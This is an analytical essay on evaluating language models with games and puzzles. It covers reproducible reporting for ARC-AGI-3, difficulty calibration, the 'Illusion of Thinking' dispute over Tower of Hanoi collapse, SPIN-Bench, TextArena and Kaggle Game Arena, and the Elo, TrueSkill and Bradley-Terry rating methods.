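GPT-5.6 Sol has at least four scores on ARC-AGI-3:

| Games | Harness | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-private | ARC Prize's standard harness | 7.8% |
| Public | ARC Prize's standard harness | 13.3% |
| Public | OpenAI's, with retained reasoning and compaction | 38.3% |
| Public | Zeng and colleagues', with weak games replayed | 95.4% |

To let someone else reproduce any one of these, a report needs to give the following:

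- The exact model version, its reasoning effort, and the API and settings used to reach it.
- The full prompt, including any worked examples, and the harness code, with its rules for retries and illegal moves.
- What the harness carries forward. This includes whether it keeps private reasoning, the length limit in characters or tokens, what happens at the limit, and who writes any summaries or advice.
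- Any tools, such as code execution. ARC Prize leaves these off by default and declares any that it enables.
- The set of games, their versions and seeds, and the limit on actions.
- The number of runs and the rule for choosing among them. ARC Prize uses a single run and doesn't average, while Zeng and colleagues kept the better of two for some games.
- The scoring code as well as the formula. The formula in *ARC-AGI-3* caps h / a at 1.15 before squaring it, which allows a level score of 132%, but the text gives the maximum as 115%.
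- Complete records of play. ARC Prize publishes replays, but its harness trims long replies and reasoning before sending them to the server, so the full text exists only in the tester's local files.
- The cost, which also shows who could afford to repeat the test. ARC Prize's policy caps a run at $10,000, yet every Astra run in its table cost more.
- The date of the test and of any corrections. Constantin reports that ARC Prize revised five metrics after Astra's launch, and a company can change how its service compacts a conversation without renaming the model.

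## Setting difficulty and checking that it works

A game can separate models only if some win and others lose. Scores near zero are at the test's floor, and scores near the maximum are at its ceiling. In *The Token Games*, GPT-5.4 solved 450 of the 455 puzzles its opponents set and GPT-5.5 solved 482 of 494, so the puzzles can't show which of the two is stronger. They still separate old models from new ones, since GPT-4o solved only 127 of 611.

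With graded difficulty, people write a fixed set of levels by hand, like the four in LogicGame. These levels are easy to inspect, and because they never change, scores stay comparable over time. But once models master the top level, somebody has to write a harder one. With controllable difficulty, the tester can quickly make puzzles harder by raising a parameter such as the size of the board, although nobody may have looked at the resulting puzzles. *Evaluating Interactive Reasoning in Large Language Models* combines the two approaches. Its programs can vary the length of a hidden sequence or the depth of a tree, but the benchmark fixes five sizes for each game.

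### From a seed to a solvable puzzle

A generator takes a seed and some parameters and returns one instance. For a 4×4 Sudoku, it could work like this:

```
def generate(seed, min_empty, max_empty):
    rng = Random(seed)
    solution = random_full_grid(rng)
    blanks = rng.randint(min_empty, max_empty)
    return erase(solution, blanks, rng)
```

A puzzle made by blanking cells in a solved grid always has a solution, but it may have several if too many cells are blank. *RLVE* makes its Sudoku puzzles this way, so its verifier checks an answer against the rules instead of comparing it with the original grid.

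A generator can also start from the goal and work backwards. For example, a scrambled Rubik's cube is always solvable because reversing the scramble solves it. The length of the scramble is a poor measure of difficulty, though, because later turns can undo earlier ones, and an ordinary cube is never more than 20 turns from solved. If neither method suits a game, the builder can create positions at random and discard those that a solver can't solve.

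The number of blanks in a Sudoku can mislead too. Stojanovski and colleagues give this example from Reasoning Gym:

```
4 _ _ _
_ 3 _ _
_ 1 3 _
_ _ _ _
```

Twelve of the 16 cells are blank, the most that the default settings allow, yet the player never has to guess. The second column is missing a 2 and a 4. The top row already has a 4, so the 2 goes at the top of the column and the 4 at the bottom. The player can fill in every other cell with the same kind of step.

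### Reasoning Gym's settings

Stojanovski and colleagues built their tasks on three principles: a program can check every answer, the space of possible solutions is large, and parameters control the difficulty. The large solution space is meant to reward general strategies over memorised answers and tricks. They distinguish three kinds of parameter:

- Difficulty parameters make an instance harder, for example by adding nodes to a graph or letters to a word.
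- Structural parameters change what kind of problem it is, for example its number of dimensions or the type of constraint.
- Stylistic parameters change only the presentation, such as the names of variables. If a model's score moves when only these change, the test is partly measuring how well the model copes with the wording.

A change in a puzzle's structure can offset an increase in difficulty. For example, Reasoning Gym's Tower of Hanoi has three or four pegs. Ten discs take 1,023 moves with three pegs but only 49 with four, which is fewer than the 127 moves needed for seven discs with three pegs.

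The researchers tested the models on most tasks at an easy and a hard setting, with no worked examples in the prompt (zero-shot).

| Task | Easy | Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | 3–7 discs | 5–10 discs |
| Sokoban | 6–10 cells per side | 10–15 cells per side |
| Rotating a grid of numbers | 2–10 cells per side | 25–50 cells per side |
| Sudoku, 9×9 | 30–50 blanks | 30–50 blanks |
| Sudoku, 4×4 | 8–12 blanks | 6–10 blanks |

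The large Sudoku has the same easy and hard settings, and the small Sudoku has fewer blanks on hard than on easy, which should make the hard version easier. Rotating a grid gets harder, but mainly because the model may have to copy 2,500 numbers without a mistake.

On the hard settings, the reasoning models o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1 and Grok 3 Mini scored 63.5%, 59.5% and 55.1%. Llama 4 Maverick scored 41.5%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 40.3% and Gemma 3 27B 20.3%. Even the best models scored below 50% on the games and on the "cognition" tasks, which often present pictures or spatial patterns as text. These scores date from 2025, and the models' makers have since replaced these models several times.

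The table shows the largest drops, in percentage points, that Stojanovski and colleagues report for o3-mini between the easy and hard settings, along with DeepSeek-R1's drops in the same categories.

| Category | Tasks | o3-mini | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 2 | 71.9 | 61.8 |
| Graphs | 6 | 33.8 | 29.6 |
| Geometry | 4 | 33.1 | 11.8 |
| Algorithms | 32 | 25.6 | 27.9 |

The researchers call these falls a "difficulty cliff" and conclude that the models' skills are shallow, perhaps because they learn solution templates instead of robust strategies. But scores at only two settings can't distinguish a cliff from a steady decline. The hard setting also often changes several parameters at once. In polynomial multiplication, it raises the number of polynomials, their number of terms and the size of the values, so nobody can tell which change caused the errors.

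### A longer puzzle with the same procedure

*RLVE* requires that solving a problem at one difficulty level include solving an easier one. For example, a model that can sort eleven numbers can also sort ten, because it could add a number smaller than all the others and sort the longer list. This rule prevents a higher level from being easier by accident, but it doesn't ensure that the higher level needs deeper reasoning.

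Tower of Hanoi satisfies the rule, since a player who moves ten discs has to move nine along the way. But with three pegs, the same routine solves it at any size. On odd-numbered moves, the player moves the smallest disc one peg, always in the same direction. On even-numbered moves, the player makes the only legal move that doesn't involve the smallest disc. Each extra disc roughly doubles the number of moves, from 1,023 for ten discs to 2,047 for eleven, but gives the player nothing new to work out. A test with more discs therefore mostly measures whether the player can keep following the routine and tracking the position without a mistake.

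### The dispute over "The Illusion of Thinking"

*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025) tested reasoning models on progressively larger versions of four puzzles: Tower of Hanoi, Checker Jumping (two rows of counters swap places), River Crossing and Blocks World (the player restacks a set of blocks). Each model had 25 attempts at each size, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 could write up to 64,000 tokens per attempt.

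In every puzzle, accuracy fell to nearly zero beyond a certain size. In Tower of Hanoi, Claude solved five discs almost every time and eight discs almost never. As puzzles approached the size where accuracy collapsed, the models also began to write less reasoning, although they had plenty of tokens left. The Apple researchers concluded that the models lack problem-solving abilities that generalise. The paper drew wide press coverage and several rebuttals.

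#### Output limits

*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a reply written mostly by Claude Opus, estimates that each move takes about 10 tokens to write. At that rate, a twelve-disc solution takes 40,950 tokens and a thirteen-disc solution takes 81,910, which is over the limit. Shojaee and colleagues have since removed puzzles with more than twelve discs.

The token limit doesn't explain the collapse, because eight discs need only 2,550 tokens. Lawsen accepts that accuracy fell well before the limit and argues that the models chose to cut their answers short. One model did write that it would stop to avoid making its answer too long. But with eight discs, the models in Shojaee and colleagues' tests typically made their first wrong move around move 40 or 50. If a model had only stopped early, its list would have been incomplete but contained no wrong moves.

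In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) removed the need for long answers by asking Gemini 2.5 Pro for a few Tower of Hanoi moves at a time, starting each request from the position it had reached. With ten trials per size, the model still struggled at around eight discs. Two copies of the model taking turns to propose moves did worse, struggling from four discs on and often moving discs back and forth indefinitely without breaking a rule.

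Lawsen also asked several models to write a program that prints the solution for 15 discs, and reported very high accuracy in a small number of trials. This shows that the models can reproduce the procedure, which appears in many programming textbooks, but not that they can work through hundreds of moves without running code.

#### Impossible river crossings

In River Crossing, several actors and their agents have to cross a river in a small boat. An actor may not be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too. With a three-seat boat, the puzzle can be solved only for up to five pairs. The original tests also used a three-seat boat for six or more pairs, and counted every attempt at these impossible puzzles as a failure.

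Shojaee and colleagues have removed these puzzles and point out that most of their models already failed with three pairs, a puzzle that takes only 11 crossings. But Dellibarda Varela and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Pro had little trouble with puzzles that use a two-seat boat, which is enough for at most three pairs. The early failures may therefore reflect particular models more than a general limit.

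Gemini also solved the puzzle with 100 pairs and a four-seat boat, yet it struggled with four or five pairs and three seats. With four seats, one pair can ferry the others across one pair at a time, so everyone stays with their own agent. This takes 197 crossings but almost no planning. With three seats, the pairs have to split up, and the player has to work out who can safely wait with whom, which makes the smaller puzzle much harder.

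An impossible puzzle can be a fair test if "no solution" counts as a correct answer. The prompt needs to say so, because a model may not give that answer unprompted. In *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits*, Yang and Wang (2026) found that Claude Opus 5 rejected every impossible engineering design when asked only whether it was feasible, but accepted some of the same designs when asked for a full answer.

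#### Why accuracy falls so steeply

Shojaee and colleagues also put an algorithm for solving the puzzle in the prompt, and accuracy still collapsed at about the same puzzle size. They take this as evidence that models have trouble following logical steps. The evidence is weak for Checker Jumping because its algorithm is a search that tries one move after another and backs up when it gets stuck. Following it by hand can take as much work as solving the puzzle without it. The Tower of Hanoi result is more convincing because that algorithm spells out the solution.

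In *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, Raju and Netrapalli (2026) ran a similar test with ten discs but asked for only the first c moves. They labelled the discs at random so that a memorised solution wouldn't work, and gave the models a rule for choosing which disc to move. Accuracy still fell as c grew. They argue that small errors in attention, which a model uses to draw on earlier tokens, build up until the model writes a wrong token.

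Their formula for accuracy has two parameters: r, a rate of noise, and q, roughly the number of different ways to go wrong. When q is 2, it simplifies to

accuracy = 1 − e^(−1/(rc²))

The table compares this curve with that of a player whose chance of error is the same on every move. The numbers are illustrative, with r set to 0.0001 and both players at 63% for 100 moves.

| Moves | Same chance of error on every move | Errors that build up |
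|---|---|---|
| 31 (5 discs) | 87% | nearly 100% |
| 100 | 63% | 63% |
| 127 (7 discs) | 56% | 46% |
| 255 (8 discs) | 31% | 14% |
| 1,023 (10 discs) | 1% | 1% |

The second curve stays flat for longer and then drops faster, which is closer to Claude's results between five and eight discs. Across eight tasks and about 200,000 prompts, Raju and Netrapalli found that their formula usually fitted well, while a constant chance of error did not. Their formula failed completely when Gemini 2.5 Pro did ordinary addition, possibly because the model used different methods for numbers of different lengths.

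A good fit doesn't prove that attention errors are the cause, since other causes could produce a similar curve. The theory also doesn't explain why, in Shojaee and colleagues' tests, Claude sometimes made over 100 correct moves with ten discs but failed before move 50 with twelve. If errors only built up with each move, the number of discs shouldn't matter that much. Raju and Netrapalli always used ten discs, so their experiment can't settle this.

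The fall in accuracy was therefore real for the models of 2025, and neither the token limit nor the impossible crossings can explain the drop in Tower of Hanoi. The broader claim about reasoning does not follow. Carrying out a known procedure for 255 moves is a useful ability to measure, but a model that fails at it may still be good at solving new problems.

#### Cliffs on a graph

Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, tested newer models, including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, on nine adjustable puzzles. They still report sharp falls, often of more than 50%. They define the collapse threshold as the point where accuracy falls fastest as the difficulty parameter λ rises:

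λ* = arg max |d accuracy / dλ|

Even a gradual decline has a steepest point, so finding a threshold doesn't show that accuracy collapsed. Utsho and colleagues also propose that accuracy should decline gradually if a model is genuinely reasoning, while an abrupt fall points to pattern matching. But in Tower of Hanoi, an abrupt fall can come from plotting accuracy against the number of discs, because each extra disc doubles the number of moves. A player who consistently gets 99.9% of moves right solves 77% of puzzles with eight discs, 36% with ten and 2% with twelve. Plotting accuracy against the number of moves would give a fairer picture.

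The mistakes are often more informative than the curve. *BeyondBench* (2025) describes a seven-disc Tower of Hanoi attempt by the small model Qwen3-4B. The attempt went wrong at move 23 and ended after 63 moves, the right number for six discs, with the model reporting that all the discs had arrived. *LEAD* (2026) gives the model the best strategy and has it write the new position after every move. If the move is wrong, the model misapplied the strategy. If the move is right but the position is wrong, the error was in tracking the discs.

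### Calibrating a game

To calibrate a game, the tester changes one parameter at a time, runs several models at each setting and plots their accuracy. The sweep below uses Sokoban with one to six boxes and 100 boards per setting. The numbers are invented. The last column gives the typical number of positions that a search program examines before finding a solution.

| Boxes | Model A | Model B | Model C | Positions searched |
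|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98% | 99% | 100% | 60 |
| 2 | 81% | 95% | 99% | 900 |
| 3 | 42% | 84% | 97% | 11,000 |
| 4 | 12% | 55% | 90% | 95,000 |
| 5 | 13% | 57% | 88% | 90,000 |
| 6 | 1% | 18% | 61% | 1,200,000 |

One box is too easy to be useful. Four boxes is the best single setting because it separates A from B by 43 points and B from C by 35. With three boxes, C scores near the ceiling, and with six, A scores at the floor. Averaging over all six settings would shrink the gaps to 27 and 21 points.

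Five boxes are no harder than four, for the models or for the search program. The generator may often put the fifth box next to its target. The tester should look at some of the boards and either fix the generator or drop the five-box setting.

The number of attempts limits how precise such a curve can be. A score near 50% has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points either way with 100 boards, and about 20 with 25 boards. A model that fails all 25 attempts, as many did in *The Illusion of Thinking*, could still have a true success rate of up to 11%.

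#### Checking against solvers and people

Comparing the models with a solver helps explain a fall in accuracy. If the models do worse at a new setting but the solver's search doesn't get longer, the board may be harder to read or the answer longer to write. The models may be using a shortcut if they do equally well when the solver's search grows.

Search effort is an imperfect measure of difficulty because it depends on the solver's method. Tower of Hanoi with ten discs and three pegs has 3¹⁰ = 59,049 possible positions. A blind search may visit nearly all of them, while a program that follows the standard routine solves the puzzle in 1,023 moves without searching. A benchmark builder who measured difficulty by blind search would overestimate how much planning the puzzle requires.

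Human solving times are another way to check difficulty, as long as the tester also records the number of moves. In the Tower of Hanoi, a person who knows the routine takes about twice as long with each extra disc, but no longer per move. In a puzzle that requires more planning, people should also pause longer before the difficult moves.

#### Keeping harder settings in reserve

In the invented sweep, C already solves 61% of the boards with six boxes, so its successor may reach the ceiling. The tester should prepare boards with seven and eight boxes and keep their seeds private. A solver can confirm that the boards have solutions. The tester also needs to check that the full solutions fit within the models' output limits, or the problem with thirteen discs will recur.

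When the best model scores about 90% on the current difficulty setting, the tester can add the next harder one and run the same models on both for a while. Otherwise, a drop from 90% to 60% could suggest that the model got worse when only the boards have changed.

*Evaluating Interactive Reasoning in Large Language Models* calibrated its games by running GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 on them and removing those with success rates above 90% or below 10%. This keeps scores at launch away from 0% and 100%. But a solvable game that almost no model could win in early 2026 may be the right difficulty a year later, so it would have been better to save those games for later use than to discard them.

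## Playing against programs, other models and people

The difficulty of a multiplayer game depends largely on the opponent. Chess is easy against a program that moves at random, but no person can beat Stockfish at full strength. The presence of other players also changes what the game measures. Unlike in a single-player puzzle such as Sokoban, a model may have to anticipate another player's plans, bluff, negotiate or cooperate.

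In a game like poker, a model's score depends partly on who else is playing, because the same move can be good against one opponent and bad against another. For example, a player with a worthless hand might bet 1 chip to try to win a pot of 2. The player gains 2 chips if the opponent folds and loses 1 if the opponent calls, so the bluff gains chips on average only if the opponent folds more than a third of the time. A verifier can check that the bet is legal, but it can't judge whether the bet is good without knowing how the opponent plays.

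A fixed program gives every model the same opponent, but it may be too strong or too weak to show which models play better. Other models offer a wider range of strength, although the pool of opponents changes with every release. People may try things that no program or model would, but they are slow and expensive, and they differ from one another.

### SPIN-Bench: from planning alone to negotiating

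SPIN-Bench starts with single-player planning problems, then adds an opponent in three board games, teammates in the card game Hanabi, and rivals who can talk to each other in the strategy game Diplomacy.

#### Planning problems

The first part has 1,280 tasks in 21 domains, each with its own objects and actions. Yao and colleagues describe the tasks in PDDL, a standard formal language for planning. Each task has a starting state, a goal, and a set of actions with fixed conditions and effects. The model writes a complete plan, and a program checks whether the plan is valid and reaches the goal.

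Besides accuracy, the paper reports a score called N-step look ahead:

look ahead = (C₁S₁ + C₂S₂ + … + C_N S_N) / N

N is the number of tasks, Sᵢ is the number of steps that task i needs, and Cᵢ is 1 if the model solves it and 0 if not. The name is misleading, because OpenAI's score of 16.1 for o1 doesn't necessarily mean that the model was looking 16 steps ahead. Dividing the score by the accuracy gives a more useful number, the average length of the tasks the model solved. For o1, that is 16.1 / 0.586, or about 27 steps. GPT-4o solved only 9% of the tasks, and those averaged 7 steps.

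The checker also shows how a plan failed. GPT-4o's plans broke a constraint in 82% of tasks. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's did so in only 29%, but in another 45% its plan broke no constraint but didn't reach the goal. These two kinds of failure are much harder to tell apart in a match, where a sound plan can fail because the opponent had a better one.

In ten of the domains, the drop in o1's accuracy was more closely related to the total number of possible states and actions than to the number of legal actions at each step. Yao and colleagues suggest that future choices make the task harder for the model even when it has few legal actions at the current step. Larger domains probably also need longer plans, which would produce the same pattern.

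#### Board games against a solver

The models next played tic-tac-toe and Connect Four against a solver, and chess against Stockfish at level 20, its highest setting. They lost every game of Connect Four and chess, so those two games could not show which models were stronger. The models could not have avoided losing any Connect Four game in which the solver moved first, because the first player can always force a win.

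Scores in the table are percentages, except for Hanabi, which is scored out of 25 points. "Top three" is the share of moves that the solver rated among the three best.

| Model | Plans correct | Tic-tac-toe draws | Connect Four, top three | Chess, top three | Hanabi, 2 players | Hanabi, 5 players |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 58.6 | 70 | 83.1 | 45.9 | 16.4 | 14.2 |
| o3-mini | 51.3 | 20 | 74.2 | 52.8 | 8.8 | 8.0 |
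| DeepSeek-R1 | 44.3 | 10 | 78.9 | 47.8 | 6.0 | 13.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 20.6 | 60 | 78.9 | 49.5 | 8.2 | 8.4 |
| GPT-4o | 8.8 | 0 | 84.1 | 32.2 | 6.6 | 4.6 |
| GPT-4-turbo | 5.6 | 60 | 83.8 | 38.7 | 5.2 | 6.0 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 5.8 | 0 | 79.5 | 25.4 | 2.4 | 1.4 |

The top-three share can be used to compare models that all lose. It is fairly informative in chess, where a random player with 30 legal moves would score only 10%. In Connect Four, a random player scores 3/7, or 43%, when all seven columns are open, so the models' scores of 74% to 84% are less impressive than they look. Llama-3.3-70B also scored higher than o3-mini on this measure, although it did badly at everything else.

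The measure also gives every move the same weight. When the solver has three discs in a row and an open fourth space, only one column stops it from winning, but two losing columns still count as top-three moves. A model could choose a top-three move every turn and still lose at the first threat. Measuring how much each move worsens the position, as Pleiss and colleagues did in chess, would penalize that mistake.

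Tic-tac-toe is the only board game in which any model drew, but the results look noisy. All the draw rates are multiples of 10%, as they would be if each model played ten games. If GPT-4-turbo drew six games out of ten, its true rate could be anywhere from about 26% to 88%.

These few games have a large effect on the overall score, which is the average of ten numbers: planning accuracy, three draw rates, two top-three shares and four Hanabi scores converted to percentages. Tic-tac-toe therefore counts as much as all 1,280 planning tasks. GPT-4-turbo scored 27.5 overall and GPT-4o scored 20.8. Tic-tac-toe draws account for 6.0 of the 6.7 points between them.

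#### Teammates in Hanabi and Minecraft

In Hanabi, two to five players work together to lay out cards of each colour in order. Each player can see everyone's cards except their own. Players can share information only by giving a limited number of hints, each of which points out the cards of one colour or number in a teammate's hand. A good hint often conveys more than the colour or number. If a teammate points out a single red card, the player holding it has to work out why the teammate chose that card, and may conclude that it is safe to play.

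To compare the models with people, Yao and colleagues collected 54,977 human games from BoardGameGeek, a website for board-game hobbyists. They conclude that no model came close to even the first quartile, the score that three quarters of human games reach. That seems too strong for the best results, since o1 averaged 16.4 with two players and DeepSeek-R1 averaged 16.0 with three, both within the paper's typical human range of 15 to 25 points. People who record their games there are also probably keener than most players, and may not record bad games.

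The paper attributes o1's decline in Hanabi, from 16.4 points with two players to 14.2 with five, to the difficulty of coordinating knowledge among more players. But almost all the Hanabi averages are multiples of 0.2, which suggests five games per setting, and a 2.2-point gap could easily be due to chance. The game also changes with group size, because players in larger groups hold fewer cards.

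Language models have since cooperated in far longer games. In *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft*, Faldor, Singh and Raileanu (2026) placed four copies of Google's model in a new world and told them to defeat the Ender Dragon, the game's final boss. Each agent controlled its player by writing programs, and the team coordinated through the game's chat and a shared memory. Without assigned roles, the agents divided the work, shared what they learned and recovered each other's items. They won after 27 hours, 2,783 programs and 605 deaths. Destroying the ten crystals that heal the dragon took 13 of those hours.

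This was one run on Easy difficulty, so it shows that such a team can win, but not how often. Measuring how much the teamwork contributed would require a comparison with one agent playing alone. All four agents were the same model, which may have made it easy for them to predict one another. A test of whether a model cooperates well in general should also pair it with other models and with people.

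#### Negotiation in Diplomacy

Diplomacy is a board game about conquering Europe. Players write their orders in secret and carry them out at the same time. Alliances matter because a unit can support another player's attack, but players can promise support and then withhold it. Territories called supply centres allow a player to maintain armies and fleets, and they decide who wins.

Yao and colleagues ran the game with and without a negotiation phase. These are their results with four agents:

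| Model | Supply centres, no negotiation | Supply centres, negotiation | Successful attacks, no negotiation | Successful attacks, negotiation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 17 | 10 | 44% | 83% |
| o1-preview | 15 | 11 | 69% | 67% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 16 | 16 | 47% | 47% |
| GPT-4o | 15 | 17 | 33% | 37% |
| GPT-4-turbo | 7 | 8 | 14% | 36% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0 | 5 | 23% | 20% |

When o1 could negotiate, it held fewer supply centres, but a larger share of its attacks succeeded and its success rate for ordinary moves rose from 70% to 85%. These higher success rates count against the paper's conclusion that intense social interaction can disrupt a strong model's planning, because disrupted planning should have made more of its orders fail.

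Perhaps o1 attacked less when it could negotiate. According to the paper, it gave fewer orders of every type in those games. Claude 3.7 Sonnet classified 1,864 messages from games with six agents, and o1's peaceful messages outnumbered its hostile ones by nine to one. DeepSeek-R1, whose supply centres stayed at 16, sent about as many peaceful messages as hostile ones. A peaceful player may make few mistakes and still conquer little territory. The other players could also have used the negotiations to unite against o1.

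A better test of the paper's explanation would show o1 the usual volume of messages, but without offers or threats. If its results still fell, the extra text would be the likely cause. The test would need many games, because one early betrayal can decide a game of Diplomacy.

### What an Elo rating predicts

Stockfish beat every model, so it couldn't show which of them played chess best. Yao and colleagues therefore also had the models play each other and rated them with Elo, a system that comes from chess. Each player has a number, and the difference between two players' numbers predicts the result. If R_A and R_B are the ratings of A and B, then

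A's expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) / 400))

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as 0.5. In SPIN-Bench's chess matches, o1-preview has a rating of 1395 and GPT-4-turbo 1265. The 130-point lead predicts that o1-preview will score about 68% against GPT-4-turbo. Two models that both score zero against Stockfish can thus be far apart in strength.

After each game, a player's rating changes by K × (actual score − expected score), where K is a number that the tester chooses, so surprising results change ratings more than expected ones. With K at 32, o1-preview would gain about 10 points for beating GPT-4-turbo, lose 6 for a draw and lose 22 for a defeat.

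Only the differences between ratings matter, because adding 1,000 points to every player's rating wouldn't change the predictions. SPIN-Bench starts its models at 1000, so o1-preview's chess rating of 1395 doesn't mean it is as strong as a club player with that rating. The Connect Four table includes a human rating of 1692, which is 315 points above o1-preview's, so the model would be expected to score 14% against a person. The chess table has no human rating for comparison.

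Ratings can also disagree with results against a solver. In tic-tac-toe, GPT-4o is rated 1025 and GPT-4-turbo 857, so GPT-4o should score about 72% against GPT-4-turbo. Yet GPT-4-turbo drew 60% of its games with the solver, while GPT-4o lost all of its games. With so few games, this may be chance, but the two kinds of opponent also require different skills. A player can draw with a perfect program by avoiding mistakes, but to beat weak players it also has to exploit their mistakes.

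### TextArena's online matches

TextArena relies on matches more than SPIN-Bench does. It had 74 games when its paper came out: 16 for one player, 47 for two and 11 for more. Some are familiar, some have slightly altered rules and others are new. Researchers can run the games on their own machines or submit a model to an online system, where it plays other models and people. Guertler and colleagues had evaluated 283 models this way by spring 2025, including 64 that the platform hosts.

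#### TrueSkill

TextArena's online system uses TrueSkill, which was designed for matching players in competitive games. TrueSkill gives each player a mean, μ, which is the best estimate of the player's skill, and a standard deviation, σ, which measures the uncertainty of that estimate. Every model starts at μ = 25 and σ = 25/3, or about 8.3, so a new model's skill probably lies between 8 and 42.

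The table works through two matches with TrueSkill's standard settings, in a game without draws. Each cell gives μ, with σ in brackets.

| Match | Winner before | Winner after | Loser before | Loser after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A new model beats another new model | 25 (8.3) | 29.2 (7.2) | 25 (8.3) | 20.8 (7.2) |
| An established model beats a new one | 25 (1.0) | 25.1 (1.0) | 25 (8.3) | 19.6 (6.3) |

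In the second match, the loser's estimate falls by more than five points and the winner's barely moves, because the system already has plenty of evidence about the winner. Basic Elo with a fixed K would change both ratings by the same amount. TrueSkill also handles teams and games with more than two players, and Guertler and colleagues found that it reached a reliable estimate faster than Elo.

A leaderboard that shows only the mean leaves out this uncertainty. If two models have means of 30 and 28, each with a σ of 2, the lower-ranked model still has about a 24% chance of being the stronger one.

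#### Averages and repeated entries

TextArena tags each game with up to five of its ten soft skills and gives each tag a weight. A model's score for a skill is the weighted average of its ratings on the relevant games. For example, a model rated 30 in a game where bluffing has a weight of 0.6, and 20 in a game where it has a weight of 0.2, has a bluffing score of (0.6 × 30 + 0.2 × 20) / 0.8 = 27.5.

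This average treats a point in one game as equal to a point in another, which may not be true. A model can earn a score of 30 more easily in a game that mostly weak models have entered. To compare two models' bluffing scores fairly, a tester would need both to have played the same games against similar opponents.

TextArena places no formal limit on submissions and asks researchers to enter variants of a model under different names. Separate names make the table clearer, but multiple entries also give a developer several chances to get a high rating by luck. If someone entered 20 identical models and each rating had a random error of about one point, the highest rating would be nearly two points too high on average.

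### Cycles and changing opponents

Elo and TrueSkill both rate players on a single scale from weak to strong, but some games don't produce such an order. In poker, a player who bluffs constantly beats one who folds too easily but loses to one who calls every bet. The player who calls every bet may in turn lose to the one who folds too easily, who bets only with strong cards.

Suppose model A beats B in 80% of matches, B beats C in 80%, and C beats A in 80%. If each pair plays equally often, the three models get the same rating, which wrongly predicts an even split between each pair. Now suppose A and B play each other 90 times but each plays C only 10 times. The Elo-style ratings that best fit these results rank A first, 192 points above B, with C halfway between them, even though C beats A in 80% of their matches.

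A model's rating can also change when its play does not. A model rated 1200 should score 76% against a pool that averages 1000. If newer models that are as strong as it is replace that pool, it will score 50%. A rating system that keeps the pool's average at 1000 will then lower the model's rating by 200 points, which could look like a decline in its play.

To avoid this, testers can keep some opponents unchanged and fix their ratings. A program at a set strength works well, as does an open model whose files the testers have saved. A hosted model is riskier because its provider may change or withdraw it. TextArena combines all its human players under the single name "Humanity", which is useful for a rough comparison but unreliable as a fixed reference. If more experts join the site, the average human player gets stronger and the models' results against Humanity get worse.

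### Kaggle Game Arena and the cost of a full tournament

Kaggle, Google's platform for data science competitions, runs a more controlled contest. Google's *Rethinking how we measure AI intelligence* announced Kaggle Game Arena in August 2025, with chess as its first game. Eight models played a single-elimination exhibition, but the rankings came from a separate tournament in which every model played every other more than a hundred times. This separation is sensible because a strong model can have one bad match. Equal numbers of matches for each pair also prevent the kind of distortion that put model A first in the example above.

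Google DeepMind added poker and Werewolf to Game Arena in February 2026 (Kelly, 2026, *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena*). Poker tests how models handle risk when they can't see the other player's cards. In Werewolf, villagers try to identify the werewolves hidden among them through discussion and votes, while the werewolves lie to survive. The game measures persuasion, deception and the ability to spot contradictions. A model's results also depend on its role and teammates, so testers need to rotate both.

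Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash led the chess and Werewolf tables in February 2026. Kelly calls the platform independent, although Google owns it and makes the leading models. Google has published the code of the games and harnesses, so outsiders can check for unfair treatment. The Werewolf table ranks models by an "Equilibrium Rating", but the announcement doesn't explain how to interpret it.

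When every model plays every other, the number of matches grows quickly. Twenty models form 190 pairs, so 100 matches per pair add up to 19,000, and each new model adds at least 2,000 more. *Schedule, Rank, Profile* (Lanctot, 2026) describes a scheduler that reduces this number by giving more matches to pairs whose order is still uncertain. If one model has already won 29 of 30 matches, another 70 are unlikely to change the ranking. The scheduler saved about 62% of episodes in eight of the ten games tested. It overstated the savings in the other two, both team games, because it counted each of their episodes as four records.

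Lanctot rates the models with the Bradley-Terry method. It uses essentially the same curve as Elo but fits all the results together, so the order of the matches doesn't matter. The method also balances the games, so a game with many quick matches can't dominate the ranking. But an adaptive schedule gives some pairs many more matches than others, which could distort the ranking if the models beat each other in a cycle. Publishing each pair's results would let readers check for this.

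### People as opponents

GameArena tests models only through live games with people. In one of its three games, based on Akinator, a person thinks of something and the model asks questions to identify it. Another is a version of the word game Taboo. In the third, the model questions a person to judge whether they are bluffing. Hu and colleagues collected more than 2,000 sessions with five models, then analysed the records for specific kinds of reasoning, such as deduction and induction.

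GameArena's game records are more informative than a list of wins. In a guessing game, a model that learns the secret is an animal and then asks whether it has an engine has failed to use its evidence, even if it later guesses correctly. The games are also meant to be entertaining, which makes it easier to attract players. In a study with 100 participants, people found GameArena more engaging than Chatbot Arena, where users compare two models' answers and choose the better one.

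Human opponents make the difficulty harder to control. In a guessing game, one person may choose a dog as the secret and another a metronome, and either may answer a question wrongly. If experienced players choose the newest model more often, it will face harder secrets than the others. Assigning people to models at random removes this bias, but easy and hard secrets still take many sessions to balance out. Recording each player's experience also helps, because people learn how a model plays and may become harder to beat.

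A tester can't exactly repeat a game against a person. Having a second model finish a recorded conversation doesn't fix this, because the model might ask a question the person never answered. A program that knew the secret could answer in the person's place, but the test would lose some of the mistakes and surprises that were the reason for using people.

### Do opponents blur the measurement?

*KORGym* argues that opponents make reasoning harder to measure, and the SPIN-Bench results support this. GPT-4-turbo looks better than GPT-4o at tic-tac-toe when they play against a solver, but worse when they play against other models. o1's weaker results in Diplomacy could reflect its planning, its peaceful style or the other players. In a solo puzzle, every model can get the same board, and no other player's choices affect the score.

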